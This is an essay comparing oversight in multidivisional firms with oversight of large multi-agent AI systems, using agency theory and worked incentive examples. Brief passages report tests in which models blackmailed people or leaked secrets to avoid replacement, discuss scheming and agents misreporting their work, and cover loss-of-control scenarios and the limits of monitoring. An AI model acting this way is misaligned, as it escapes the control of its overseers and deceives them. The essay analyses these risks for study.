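# What organizational economics predicts about oversight in large multi-agent AI systems

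## Firms with divisions and systems of AI agents

Organizational economics studies who makes decisions inside firms, who knows what, and how people at the top get others to do work that they cannot watch. Much of it concerns large companies whose head office oversees units that know their own business better than the head office does and have their own aims. Since 2025, AI developers have built software with a similar structure. One AI program splits a job into parts, hands them to hundreds or thousands of other AI programs, and combines the results for a person who may read only the end product. Economists studied this problem in firms for decades before such software existed, and some of their results may carry over.

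### How large firms came to have divisions

Early in the twentieth century most large American industrial companies had what economists call a U-form, or unitary form. One department made the goods, another sold them, others bought materials or kept the books, and the department heads reported to a few top executives. The arrangement suited a firm with one main product. The historian Alfred Chandler described its breakdown in *Strategy and Structure* (1962), a study of DuPont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears, Roebuck.

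Freeland's *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* summarizes Chandler's explanation. Firms first grew by taking over their suppliers and distributors, which made production and distribution much cheaper. The enlarged firms then faced more decisions, and more kinds of decision, than their central executives could handle, and profits turned suddenly into large losses. The trouble lay in the departments, because in a U-form nobody below the top is responsible for a product as a whole. Production and sales are both involved in deciding how much paint to make next quarter and what to charge for it, so those decisions go up to the same few people who are supposed to be planning the company's future. Each new product line adds more such decisions.

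DuPont, an explosives maker, moved into paint and other chemical products after the First World War. In the early 1920s its executives split the company into divisions, one for each product line, each with its own production and sales. General Motors already had separate units but lacked a center strong enough to control them. Its founder, William Durant, had assembled it from a group of car makers, and an inventory crisis in 1920 exposed the weakness. Alfred Sloan, who drew up the company's new plan, kept the divisions and added a general office with statistical and financial controls. According to an American Heritage article on Chandler's work, no management expert in 1920 would have recommended the structure both companies adopted, because no organization had tried it. By 1960 it was the accepted form for large and complex American companies.

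The economist Oliver Williamson later named this structure the M-form, for "multidivisional form". By Freeland's definition, an M-form firm has both divisions, each dedicated to a product market and responsible for its own profit, and a general office that monitors, evaluates and coordinates the divisions and plans for the company as a whole. A company with divisions but little or no general office is a holding company, which is roughly what General Motors was before Sloan.

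Headquarters in an M-form does four main jobs:

- It sets each division a target, usually a profit or a return on capital.
- It allocates funds, deciding which divisions will have money to invest.
- It audits, through financial and technical staff who do not belong to the divisions they examine.
- It appoints the division managers and replaces those who disappoint.

Headquarters is not supposed to run the divisions day to day. Chandler and Williamson both thought this separation essential. It leaves operating decisions to the people closest to the facts, and the people who allocate money have no division of their own to favor. General Motors itself kept to the rule only briefly. Freeland found in the company's internal papers that Sloan wanted division managers on the committee that approved spending, while the largest shareholders, led by DuPont, wanted them off it.

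Historians and sociologists still disagree about why the form spread. *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (2000) tested five explanations. The best-fitting model centered on the power of key people in the firm to change its structure. They did so, for example, when the firm's strategy was to sell several products, as Chandler would have expected. Link (2013) compares General Motors with Ford and gives politics a larger role than Chandler did. Scholars also disagree about whether the M-form made firms more profitable.

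### What a multi-agent AI system consists of

A language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it, in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers charge by the token, so tokens are also the usual measure of how much computing a task uses. An AI agent is a language model given a role, a task and some tools, such as a search engine or a machine on which to run code. It works in a loop in which the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next command. The text the model can read at any moment is its context. Context has a size limit, and other agents do not see it unless someone arranges for them to.

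A multi-agent system combines several AI agents, commonly under an orchestrator, an AI agent that splits the task, assigns the parts to other AI agents (its sub-agents) and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes one in detail. Its models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, are long superseded, but the layout is still common. When a user asks a question, the orchestrator works out a plan and saves it to a file, because the software truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise be lost. It then creates sub-agents and gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The sub-agents search the web in parallel, each in its own context, and send back their findings. The orchestrator decides whether it has enough or needs another round. At the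 end, a separate citation agent matches the report's claims to sources.

According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on Anthropic's guidance to developers, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its task and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The orchestrator therefore receives what its sub-agents select to report, but little information about how they arrived at it. Sloan's general office at General Motors had much the same problem with Buick.

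Newer systems also commonly include shared files, automated checks and reviewer agents. According to *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski's (2026) notes from an event where developers described their practice, Clement Pang, one of the developers, advised keeping the job's specification in shared files outside any single agent's context, where all the agents can read and edit it. Automated checks are ordinary programs that run an agent's code or test whether a proof is valid. Reviewer agents check what these programs cannot. R&D World reported that Claude Science, a research product Anthropic released in mid-2026, has a coordinating agent, specialist sub-agents and a reviewer that checks citations and calculations before the user gets the results. Pang also found that reviewers who had never seen the discussion behind a piece of code regularly spotted options its author had missed. Companies use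 auditors from outside the division for a comparable reason.

Some systems have no orchestrator. Anthropic researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all of them shared a forum, and a separate agent ruled on whether each reported flaw was new and real. One such group found 266 flaws and wrote about 27 million tokens, according to a Chinese account of the research (冷眸, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, 2026). Still, the research suggests that agents currently do best in the arrangement that most resembles a firm. The Anthropic researchers judged that, in general, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and a defined answer, and have trouble when they interact as long-lived peers with no clear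 hierarchy.

The number of AI agents working together on a task has grown quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in DNA data. Researchers had prompted about 950 agents to search a very large database, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes objections to that account. The same month OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an internal system, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. That run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims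 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*. By October Anthropic was selling a feature that lets one orchestrator direct up to 1,000 sub-agents at once. In the company's own test, a single agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs hidden in a body of code, while the group consistently found 66, according to Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026).

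If all 10,000 agents in the OpenAI run worked throughout, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of one person's full-time work. Nobody could supervise that much work by reading it. OpenAI did not have to, because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it can be trusted whatever happened during the search. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that the formal verification took another 17 hours. The enzyme search had no such check. Its result needs laboratory work, and the enzymes' function was unknown when Anthropic announced it.

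### Matching the parts

The table pairs the main parts of an M-form with the nearest thing in a multi-agent system.

| In the firm | What it does there | Nearest counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Sets targets, allocates funds, audits, replaces managers | The people who commission the work, together with the orchestrator |
| Division | Runs one line of business and answers for its results | An AI agent or group of agents with its own task, tools and context |
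| Division manager | Makes the daily operating decisions | The AI agent that leads the group, or the single agent where there is no group |
| Budget | Money to spend and invest | Tokens, tool calls, running time |
| Internal price, or transfer price | What one division is charged for what another supplies | A charge in tokens or credits for using another agent's work; in the systems described above, results pass free |
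| Performance measure | Divisional profit, return on capital | Tests passed, findings accepted, a score from an AI judge |
| Internal auditor | Examines a division's accounts and operations for headquarters | Automated checks and reviewer agents |

The parallel in the budget row is closer than it may look, since firms also have to limit the resources their divisions use and probably do so with similar rules. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure facts online. Early versions of the orchestrator created as many as 50 sub-agents for a simple query. The developers then set rules for how many agents and tool calls to use: one agent and 3 to 10 calls for a plain fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison,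 and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research.

The match in the headquarters row is looser, because the orchestrator does work that people used to do. Sloan set the boundaries between divisions, whereas in many AI systems the orchestrator sets them anew for each task. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design groups of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick 2026), he wrote that he had been wrong and that AI could learn to organize work too.

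Several parts of the firm, including wages and careers, have no obvious counterpart in a system of AI agents. An agent uses tokens to do its work and cannot keep them as pay. A sub-agent usually exists for one task, so it cannot be promoted. The long-running agents that Pang described do "retire", but this means that they brief a new agent before their own context fills up.

The comparison between firms and AI systems is weakest on dismissal. A company that fires a division manager gets a different person, but an operator who shuts down a sub-agent and starts another generally gets the same model with the same behavior. To get different behavior, the operator has to change the model or its instructions, and changing the model may replace every sub-agent that acts as a division manager at once.

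Firms also have shareholders, who have a claim on whatever profit is left over. At General Motors, the DuPont company used its stake of about a quarter of the voting stock to press for the structure it wanted. An AI system has a user, a company that operates it and a developer that trained the model, but none of the three has quite the same role as a shareholder. There may also be several users with different wishes. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which agents had to share something, such as a budget or a codebase. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

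### The vocabulary of delegation

Economists analyze relations like these with agency theory, the theory of what happens when one party does work for another. The principal is the party for whom the work is done and who bears its results. The subordinate is the party to whom the principal delegates it. (Economists call the subordinate the "agent", a word better kept here for AI agents.)

Adverse selection occurs when a subordinate knows its own ability or type better than the principal does. For example, a car owner (the principal) choosing a mechanic (the subordinate) cannot tell a skilled one from a poor one, though the mechanics themselves have a fair idea. Moral hazard occurs when the principal cannot observe what the subordinate does. Once the car is in the workshop, the owner cannot see whether the mechanic replaced a worn part or a sound one.

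Agency loss puts a figure on the damage. It is the gap between what the principal would get from a faithful, fully informed subordinate and what the principal actually gets:

agency loss = *V** − *V*

Here *V** is the principal's net gain in the ideal case and *V* is the actual net gain. Suppose a quiet car is worth $900 to the owner and an honest mechanic who knew the fault would charge $200, so *V** is $700. The actual mechanic also replaces a sound part and charges $450. The owner's gain is then $450, and the agency loss is $250. Now suppose the owner pays a second garage $60 to inspect the car, and the mechanic, expecting this, charges only $250. The owner's gain rises to $590 and the loss falls to $110, of which $60 is the inspection fee. Oversight is worth buying as long as it saves more than it costs, which usually means stopping before the loss reaches zero.

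The definition does not require a dishonest subordinate. When Anthropic's early orchestrator told its sub-agents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-industry chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The sub-agents did not need aims of their own to cause the user this loss, because they were not fully informed.

An orchestrator gives orders to sub-agents but bears none of the consequences, so the people who commissioned the work remain the principal and the orchestrator is their subordinate. A salaried chief executive has a similar relationship to the shareholders.

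Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Andrew Koh, an economist, advise in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) against applying economists' conclusions about firms to AI agents just by swapping the terms in the table. They argue that too little is known about whether AI agents have stable preferences and beliefs, and that even slight differences between people and AI agents can grow large when many of them interact. This is a stronger objection to relabeling everything than to any particular result, because the results do not all need the same premises. A theorem about promotion has little application where nobody has a career. A theorem is more likely to carry over if it needs only a principal who sees less than the subordinate, or a measure that captures only part of what the principal wants. Each result about firms therefore needs a separate check of whether it still holds when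 AI agents replace the divisions and their managers.

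## What agency theory assumes, and whether AI agents fit

Agency theory bases its results on a simple model of an employer, called the principal, and a worker. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) sets out the standard version, which the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1979. The principal offers a contract that ties pay to output. The worker either accepts it or works elsewhere, and a worker who accepts then decides how hard to work. Output depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and the principal sees only the output. The principal has to find the contract that leaves the most profit, knowing that the worker will act in their own interest.

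### A worked example

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a gold mine to illustrate the problem. The mine yields $2,000 in a good period and $500 in a bad one. The chance of a good period is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if the miner shirks. For the miner, working hard is as bad as losing $10, and the employer cannot see whether the miner does it.

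Under a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, and so shirks. The employer pays the lowest possible wage, here zero, and expects a profit of

1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000.

Suppose the employer instead pays a bonus *w*, but only after a good period. Hard work raises the chance of the bonus by 1/3, so the miner works hard if *w*/3 is at least 10, which means a bonus of at least $30. Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at $100, which gives the employer

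2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ 1,433.

If hard work costs the miner $10, as stated, a bonus of $30 is enough and the expected profit is $1,480. A bonus of $100 would be right if hard work cost $33.33, but this error doesn't affect the argument.

An employer who could see effort would pay $10 for it and keep $1,490. The agency loss is therefore $490 under the fixed wage and $10 under the $30 bonus. The $10 lost under the bonus goes to the miner, who expects $20 in bonus for $10 worth of effort. Economists call this surplus an agency rent.

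The employer could in principle get the rent back by charging the miner a fee of $1,490 for the right to keep all the gold. The miner would then work hard without supervision. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for Holmström's Nobel prize, describes this as a franchise contract. The contract works only if the miner has savings and does not mind risk, because in a bad period the miner pays $1,490 for $500 worth of gold.

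The example and the standard theory behind it rest on eight premises:

- **Hidden information.** The principal cannot see what the subordinate does, or does not know how able the subordinate is.
- **Diverging aims.** The miner cares about money and ease, and the employer cares about gold.
- **Response to reward.** The prospect of a bonus changes what the miner does.
- **A cost of effort.** Working hard is unpleasant or expensive for the subordinate.
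- **Aversion to risk.** Workers dislike uncertain pay, so a principal who offers a bonus has to compensate them for the uncertainty. (The gold mine leaves this out.)
- **An outside option.** The job must be at least as good as what the subordinate could get elsewhere. (The gold mine leaves this out too.)
- **Limited liability.** The miner's pay cannot fall below zero, however badly the mine does.
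- **A lasting identity.** When the job repeats, the same person comes back with the same reputation.

### Hidden information

AI agents fit this premise well. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why an orchestrator or a person cannot see everything a sub-agent does. The sub-agent has read material that is not in anyone else's context. Its behavior depends on billions of internal numbers, called weights, that nobody can yet fully interpret. And its explanation for a decision may leave out much of the reasoning or misstate it.

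Unlike in the mine, an operator can record every command an AI agent runs and every message it sends, so much of what the principal does not know is in records it has not read. Reading them takes a person time, and Rauba and colleagues note that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than doing the task. An orchestrator is limited by the size of its context, and language models also tend to lose track of details in very long texts. Most results about moral hazard require only that monitoring is burdensome, so they do not depend on why.

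### Two ways a reward can act

A reward can change an AI agent's behavior through training or through context. In training, a developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so a reward can act only through context. If someone writes in the prompt that good work will earn points or money, the model may behave differently because it has read that text.

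A wage motivates a worker who expects to receive it and wants it. Training requires no such expectation, because the score changes the weights whether or not the model has any representation of the score. A model whose weights are fixed never receives a bonus it is promised, and could not spend one. Georgiadis describes economic models of long-term employment in which a worker whose employer withholds a promised bonus does the minimum from then on, which gives the employer a reason to pay. An operator can repeatedly break the same promise to a fixed model, and each new run will start from the same weights with no memory of it, unless someone puts the history into its context. The promise is just part of the instructions, and its effect depends on how training has shaped the model's response to such promises.

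Offering a model money often has no effect on its performance. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a grid. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy. The models were already right every time on addition, but they averaged 25% on sudoku, which left plenty of room to improve. However, the experiment capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, which limited how much extra work a model could do. The models, including top performers Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have since been superseded.

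The results are odder for Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), an offer of money raised the model's self-reported motivation before a task from 81 to 85, but its performance score fell from 5.11 to 5.01. People respond quite differently. When an auto-glass company switched from fixed pay to payment per job, output per worker rose by 44%, according to a study cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. About half of the gain came from the average worker producing more.

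Yet a stated payoff can have a large effect when it bears on which action is best. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which an AI agent can pay to look up a hidden danger that threatens another agent. Looking it up costs *k* points, and the agent also gives up 0.35 points that it could have earned on a task of its own. If the lookup leads to the right decisions, the team earns 1 point, of which the agent receives a share α. Helping therefore pays for the agent itself only if

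α > 0.35 + *k*.

For example, when *k* is 0.10, an agent with a 40% share gets 0.30 points by helping and 0.35 by working on its own task, even though the team loses a full point if it refuses to help.

Malenfant scripted the other agent's behavior and varied the share and the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, switched from refusing to helping almost exactly where the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013 in the share. It never helped just below the boundary and always helped just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point. Fable 5 did not switch. It helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its payoff, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although both models correctly worked out which choice had the higher payoff every time. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other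 agent from an unsafe choice.

The experiments are compatible. Money for correct sudokus gives a model no reason to do anything other than what the task already requires, whereas Malenfant's payoffs define the task, because they determine whether helping counts as success. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly distinguishes incentives that change a task's payoffs from those that only restate, in words, an objective the model already has. The second kind had little or no effect. Lines such as "you are graded on accuracy", which are common in the instructions of commercial AI systems, are probably of this kind.

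Changing a model's weights is more powerful but not reliable. Malenfant trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, to imitate examples of agents helping each other, and its team's success rate rose from 0.9% to 65%. Training the same model by reward alone barely changed the success rate, and imitation did not help the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

Rewards can also shape a model's prompt without being offered to the model. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. With the new instructions, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its lookups fell from 51% of opportunities to almost none. The most attractive option was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions used this pattern, so the agents could avoid that option without checking. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%. The improvement came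 from instructions that fit the original cases, not from the agents' willingness to help.

### Effort and the token bill

Most people would rather do less work for the same pay. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no inherent dislike of work, and that developers can in principle design their rewards to prevent shirking. Agents also don't tire during long tasks or pay for the tokens they use. A developer who penalizes long answers in training may produce a model that stops too early, which looks like shirking, but a bonus for effort will not fix it.

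The cost of effort returns when a separate company runs the agent and pays for its computing. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyze a client who pays such a provider a share α of the value of the result. The client sees the quality of the result but not which model the provider used or how many tokens it spent. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens *x* and then levels off:

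*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the best accuracy the model can reach and *k* measures how quickly it approaches that limit (unrelated to Malenfant's *k*). If each token costs *c*, measured in the same units as the value of accuracy, the provider buys no tokens unless its share α exceeds τ = *c*/(*Mk*). Above that level, it buys tokens until the next one would cost more than it earns, and accuracy reaches *M*(1 − τ/α). The client keeps the remaining 1 − α of the value and does best by offering the provider a share of √τ.

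If τ is 0.04, the client offers the provider a 20% share, and the provider stops at 80% of the accuracy the model could reach. A provider that received the full value of its work would reach 96%. The provider may also save money by using a cheaper model, and in the usual case it does so whenever its share is below a certain threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six pairs of openly available models on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. Simple learning programs playing client and provider settled close to the predicted terms. Paying by the token, the current standard, creates a different problem because the provider earns more when the agent uses more tokens than necessary.

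Agency theory fits here because the subordinate is a company that pays its own costs. The same mathematics applies much less to a thousand sub-agents when one operator pays for all their tokens.

### Risk, alternatives, assets and reputation

Risk aversion matters in Holmström's account because a bonus exposes the worker to bad luck. The best contract is a compromise between motivating workers and insuring them. AI agents have no income that could rise and fall, so there is nothing to insure. Hadfield and Koh cite some experiments in which language models chose among gambles much as people should according to economics textbooks, but the gambles were only described in a prompt, so the models could not lose anything. According to Georgiadis, the evidence for a compromise between motivation and insurance is weak even among people.

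AI agents also have no outside option. Models do refuse some requests, but because of what the request contains, not because another employer has offered more. The principal therefore does not have to make the job attractive, but also cannot attract better agents by rewarding good work. The other half of the auto-glass company's gain came from more productive workers joining it. With AI agents, the operator has to find out which model is better and choose it.

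Limited liability holds in an extreme form because AI agents own nothing and so cannot pay a fine or buy a franchise. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving them legal personhood, which would require assets in the agent's own name that a court could seize. Until agents can hold such assets, any financial penalty falls on a person or a company.

Agency theory also assumes that agents have a lasting identity, which AI agents mostly lack. Holmström later showed that people may work hard early in their careers, even without bonuses, to build a reputation. A sub-agent has no career to protect, and although the model behind it has a reputation, the developer profits from it. Long-running agents could have their own records, but these would require systems for identifying and registering AI agents, which Hadfield and Koh point out do not yet exist.

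### Three sources of agency loss

An AI agent without wages or a career can still serve its principal badly. The cause may be a disposition it acquired in training, a narrow local goal, or a mistake.

Training can leave dispositions that nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Rauba and colleagues rely on 2025 tests in which models from every developer tested, in at least some cases, blackmailed people or leaked secrets when the simulated situation left them no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Those models have since been superseded and the situations were contrived, so the tests show that such behavior can occur but not how often. Dispositions can also reduce agency loss, as when Fable 5 helped another agent even though this left it worse off.

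A narrow local goal comes from how someone set up the work. GPT-5.6 Sol let the team lose a point whenever its own share was too small, because it was pursuing the payoff the game assigned to it. A division manager whose bonus depends only on the division's profit may act similarly.

A model can fail through plain error without having any goal. In Malenfant's game, Mistral NeMo 12B gave its answers in a usable format only 7% of the time, so we can't tell whether it would have helped if its answers had been usable. Researchers can often test whether such errors explain a failure. Two other models, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, also gave mostly unusable answers until Malenfant let them write up to 32,768 tokens. Far more of their answers were then valid, but their teams still never succeeded, so formatting was not the only problem.

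All three causes add to the same agency loss, and a principal who sees only a bad result cannot tell them apart. But their remedies differ. An operator can change a local goal by rewriting the instructions or the scoring, and the economics of incentives is most useful here. A bad disposition may require a different model or tighter limits on what the agent can do. The operator can have the work checked for errors, which also helps with the other two causes.

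### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Rauba and colleagues argue that hidden information and conflicting goals are enough to make a multi-agent system a principal-agent problem. They treat the orchestrator as a principal, even though it does not gain or lose from the results. In their view, economists already have terms for what AI researchers call scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the principal does not share. It is moral hazard when a model is already working against its principal in secret, and adverse selection when a model behaves well until it has gained trust. In response to doubts that AI agents are rational, they say the assumption fits AI agents better than people because developers train the agents to maximize an objective.

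That reply goes too far. As Hadfield and Koh put it, AI agents are optimizers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." Fable 5, for example, nearly always helped when Malenfant scripted its partner, but in the full, unscripted game it looked up the danger in only 5.6% of cases once doing so meant losing 0.15 points. A single fixed preference about helping does not easily explain both results.

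A better case for the analogy comes from incomplete contracts, an idea Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied to AI in 2019. A complete contract would state what the subordinate must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, or a complete reward for an AI system. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives two reasons: there are too many situations to list, and human values are hard to translate into a formula even for the situations a designer foresees.

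People cope with incomplete contracts because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. An employee whose boss asks for lower electricity bills does not switch off the fire alarms, even though the contract never mentions them. An AI agent has only as much of this background as its training gave it, and Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that fill gaps the way people do. The comparison with incomplete contracts requires only a designer who cannot foresee everything and a system that acts on what the designer did specify. The AI agent does not need to earn a wage, dislike effort or have a career.

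### The dispute between Hanson and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson has used agency theory to argue that some fears about AI are exaggerated. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which people train AI systems to pursue easily measured goals, some of the systems come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson read this as a claim that AI systems would extract agency rents so large that people would end up worse off than if they had never delegated anything. He argued that economists have studied agency problems for decades and have not found rents of that size.

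Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the question to Christiano, who said the scenario does not require unusually large rents because ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer every year. People might get richer too, but their share of influence over the future would shrink, and they could lose a later conflict. Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency theory cannot settle the matter, because it can estimate how much a subordinate will extract but not what the subordinate will do with it. For example, if a worker saves up, buys a gun and shoots the employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent.

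They reach a similar conclusion about a different fear, that an AI system will do something catastrophic that its designers never thought of. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the subordinate. This assumption excludes such accidents from the start, so the models cannot be evidence against them.

Hanson's argument therefore provides little reassurance, but agency theory doesn't support Christiano's scenario either. A subordinate can accumulate rents only if it has somewhere to keep them. A long-running agent with its own accounts and passwords might have somewhere to put spare computing time, but a sub-agent that disappears at the end of its task does not.

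Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal is less capable than the subordinate. They consulted several specialists but found only two papers. This gap matters more now than it did in 2020, because AI agents increasingly do work that the people who commissioned it could not do.

### Writing and enforcing the contract

Nearly all of this theory also assumes that a court will enforce whatever the parties agree to. Another critic of Hanson, Stuart Armstrong, objected that human institutions may not be able to hold advanced AI to a contract. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would notice breaches and stop using AI. This works only if people notice, and an AI agent may misreport what it has done.

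For present systems, the more pressing difficulty is defining good work and then recognizing it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, performance pay requires that the parties can describe the performance in enough detail beforehand and verify it afterwards. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof met both requirements, but Anthropic's enzyme search met neither, since nobody could describe the discovery in advance.

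The Academy's example of this difficulty is industrial research. When both the goal and the result are hard to define, the economist Oliver Hart and his collaborators look at who has the right to decide rather than who gets paid for what. The closest equivalent for AI agents is permissions, which determine whether an agent may release code, spend money or contact a customer without approval. Permissions do not depend on how a model responds to rewards, but they work only if the agent cannot get around them.

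### A test for carrying results over

A result about firms applies to AI agents if the premises of its proof hold for them, however similar or different the two situations look. According to Holmström's best-known theorem, the informativeness principle, pay should depend on any signal that adds information about what the subordinate did. For example, a company should judge its chief executive partly by how its competitors are doing, because this separates the executive's work from the luck of the market. The proof depends on the worker's dislike of risk, because removing luck from pay makes it cheaper to motivate someone who fears a bad year. AI agents receive no pay, so the theorem does not apply to them, even though an operator who compares each agent's score with the scores of others on equally hard tasks is doing something similar. Removing luck from the scores may still be a good idea,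 since a developer who trains on noisy scores will sometimes reinforce the wrong behavior, but that is a separate argument about training and needs its own evidence.

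## Dividing the work and losing the overall aim

According to Williamson's M-form hypothesis, a large firm with divisions and a strong headquarters comes closer to maximizing profit and minimizing cost than it would under other structures, particularly the U-form. One reason, which Chandler also gave, is that divisions leave headquarters time for strategy. The other is that headquarters can judge a manager by the division's profit, because the division controls nearly everything that affects it. In a U-form, paint sales depend on both the factory and the sales force, so each can blame the other when sales are poor.

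Both reasons apply only if the work divides cleanly. Some of what a firm's owners want, such as staying within the law, is not the job of any one division. Similarly, when an orchestrator splits a task among AI agents, some of the task's requirements do not belong to any one agent.

### Which structure makes managers easier to compare

Headquarters can separate a manager's work from luck by comparing managers with one another. In *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*, Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000) worked out which structure makes such comparisons more informative. In one version of their model, a company makes two types of car and has two departments, production and purchasing. Demand for each car and each department's costs may shift. A manager can prepare for these shocks, but headquarters sees only the results.

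What matters is how much luck is left in a manager's result after headquarters has compared it with a colleague's. In the simplest case, where luck has variance σ² for both managers and correlation ρ between them, the remaining variance is

σ²(1 − ρ²).

Suppose luck adds a variance of 100 to each manager's results. If the luck of two car division heads has a correlation of 0.8, because rising petrol prices hurt both, comparing their results reduces that variance to 36. If the luck of the production and purchasing heads has a correlation of only 0.3, the comparison reduces it only to 91. In this case, the M-form gives headquarters much better information about its managers. The U-form would give better information if the departments' luck were more closely correlated than the divisions'.

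Maskin and colleagues checked this condition on 520 Chinese state-owned enterprises from 1986 to 1991, treating provinces as divisions and industries as departments. In 44 of 63 comparisons, provinces did better on both variances that matter. The other 19 were mixed, and industries never did better on both. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparisons reuse the same five provinces and three industries, and six years of data were too few for a formal test.

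The theorem applies to AI better than most results about incentives do, because its proof does not depend on what the managers want. The proof shows that headquarters could reproduce the less informative results by adding random noise to the more informative ones, so it can do anything with the better information that it could do with the worse. An operator can therefore learn more about which instructions or models work best by having five AI agents each write a complete market report than by having one agent search, a second calculate and a third write.

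However, agents that run on the same model share its flaws. Comparing their work shows only the differences, so it misses mistakes they all make. If all five reports omit the same legal warning, ranking them will not reveal the omission.

### When to leave decisions to the divisions

Divisions also have to fit together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied a firm with two divisions whose managers each know their own market. A multinational that designs a product for two regions is one example. Each design should suit local taste, but similar designs are cheaper to make. The first division's profit, measured from the best it could achieve, is

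π₁ = −(*d*₁ − θ₁)² − δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two designs, θ₁ is the ideal design for the first region, and δ is the importance of coordination. The second division's profit has the same form.

Suppose δ is 1 and the two ideals are 10 and 0. If each division builds its own ideal, the firm loses 200. If both regions get a single design of 5, the firm loses 50. A fully informed headquarters would choose designs of 6 and 4, and the firm would lose 40.

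But headquarters knows only what the managers report. The first manager expects headquarters to compromise, so has a reason to report an ideal above 10. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more and the managers exaggerate more. If the managers make the decisions themselves, they also exaggerate to each other. But they do so less as coordination becomes more important, because each then needs to know what the other will do.

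The better structure depends on how much the managers favor their own divisions. Let λ be the weight a manager puts on the profit of their own division, with 1 − λ on the other's. If λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), the firm does better by leaving decisions to the managers, however important coordination is. Headquarters should decide only if both the bias and the need for coordination are large. Sloan's General Technical Committee at General Motors, set up in 1923, fits the first case. It gave engineers from different divisions a place to exchange ideas but had no authority over the divisions.

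Most sub-agents have no division of their own to favor, which corresponds to λ = 1/2. In the model, such managers report everything truthfully and both structures achieve the best possible result. Real AI agents still lose information when they work together, because sub-agents usually pass on only summaries. Team theory, an older branch of economics, is therefore a better guide. As Alonso and colleagues explain, it assumes that everyone works for the same goal but sending and processing information takes time and other resources.

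### How firms with divisions performed

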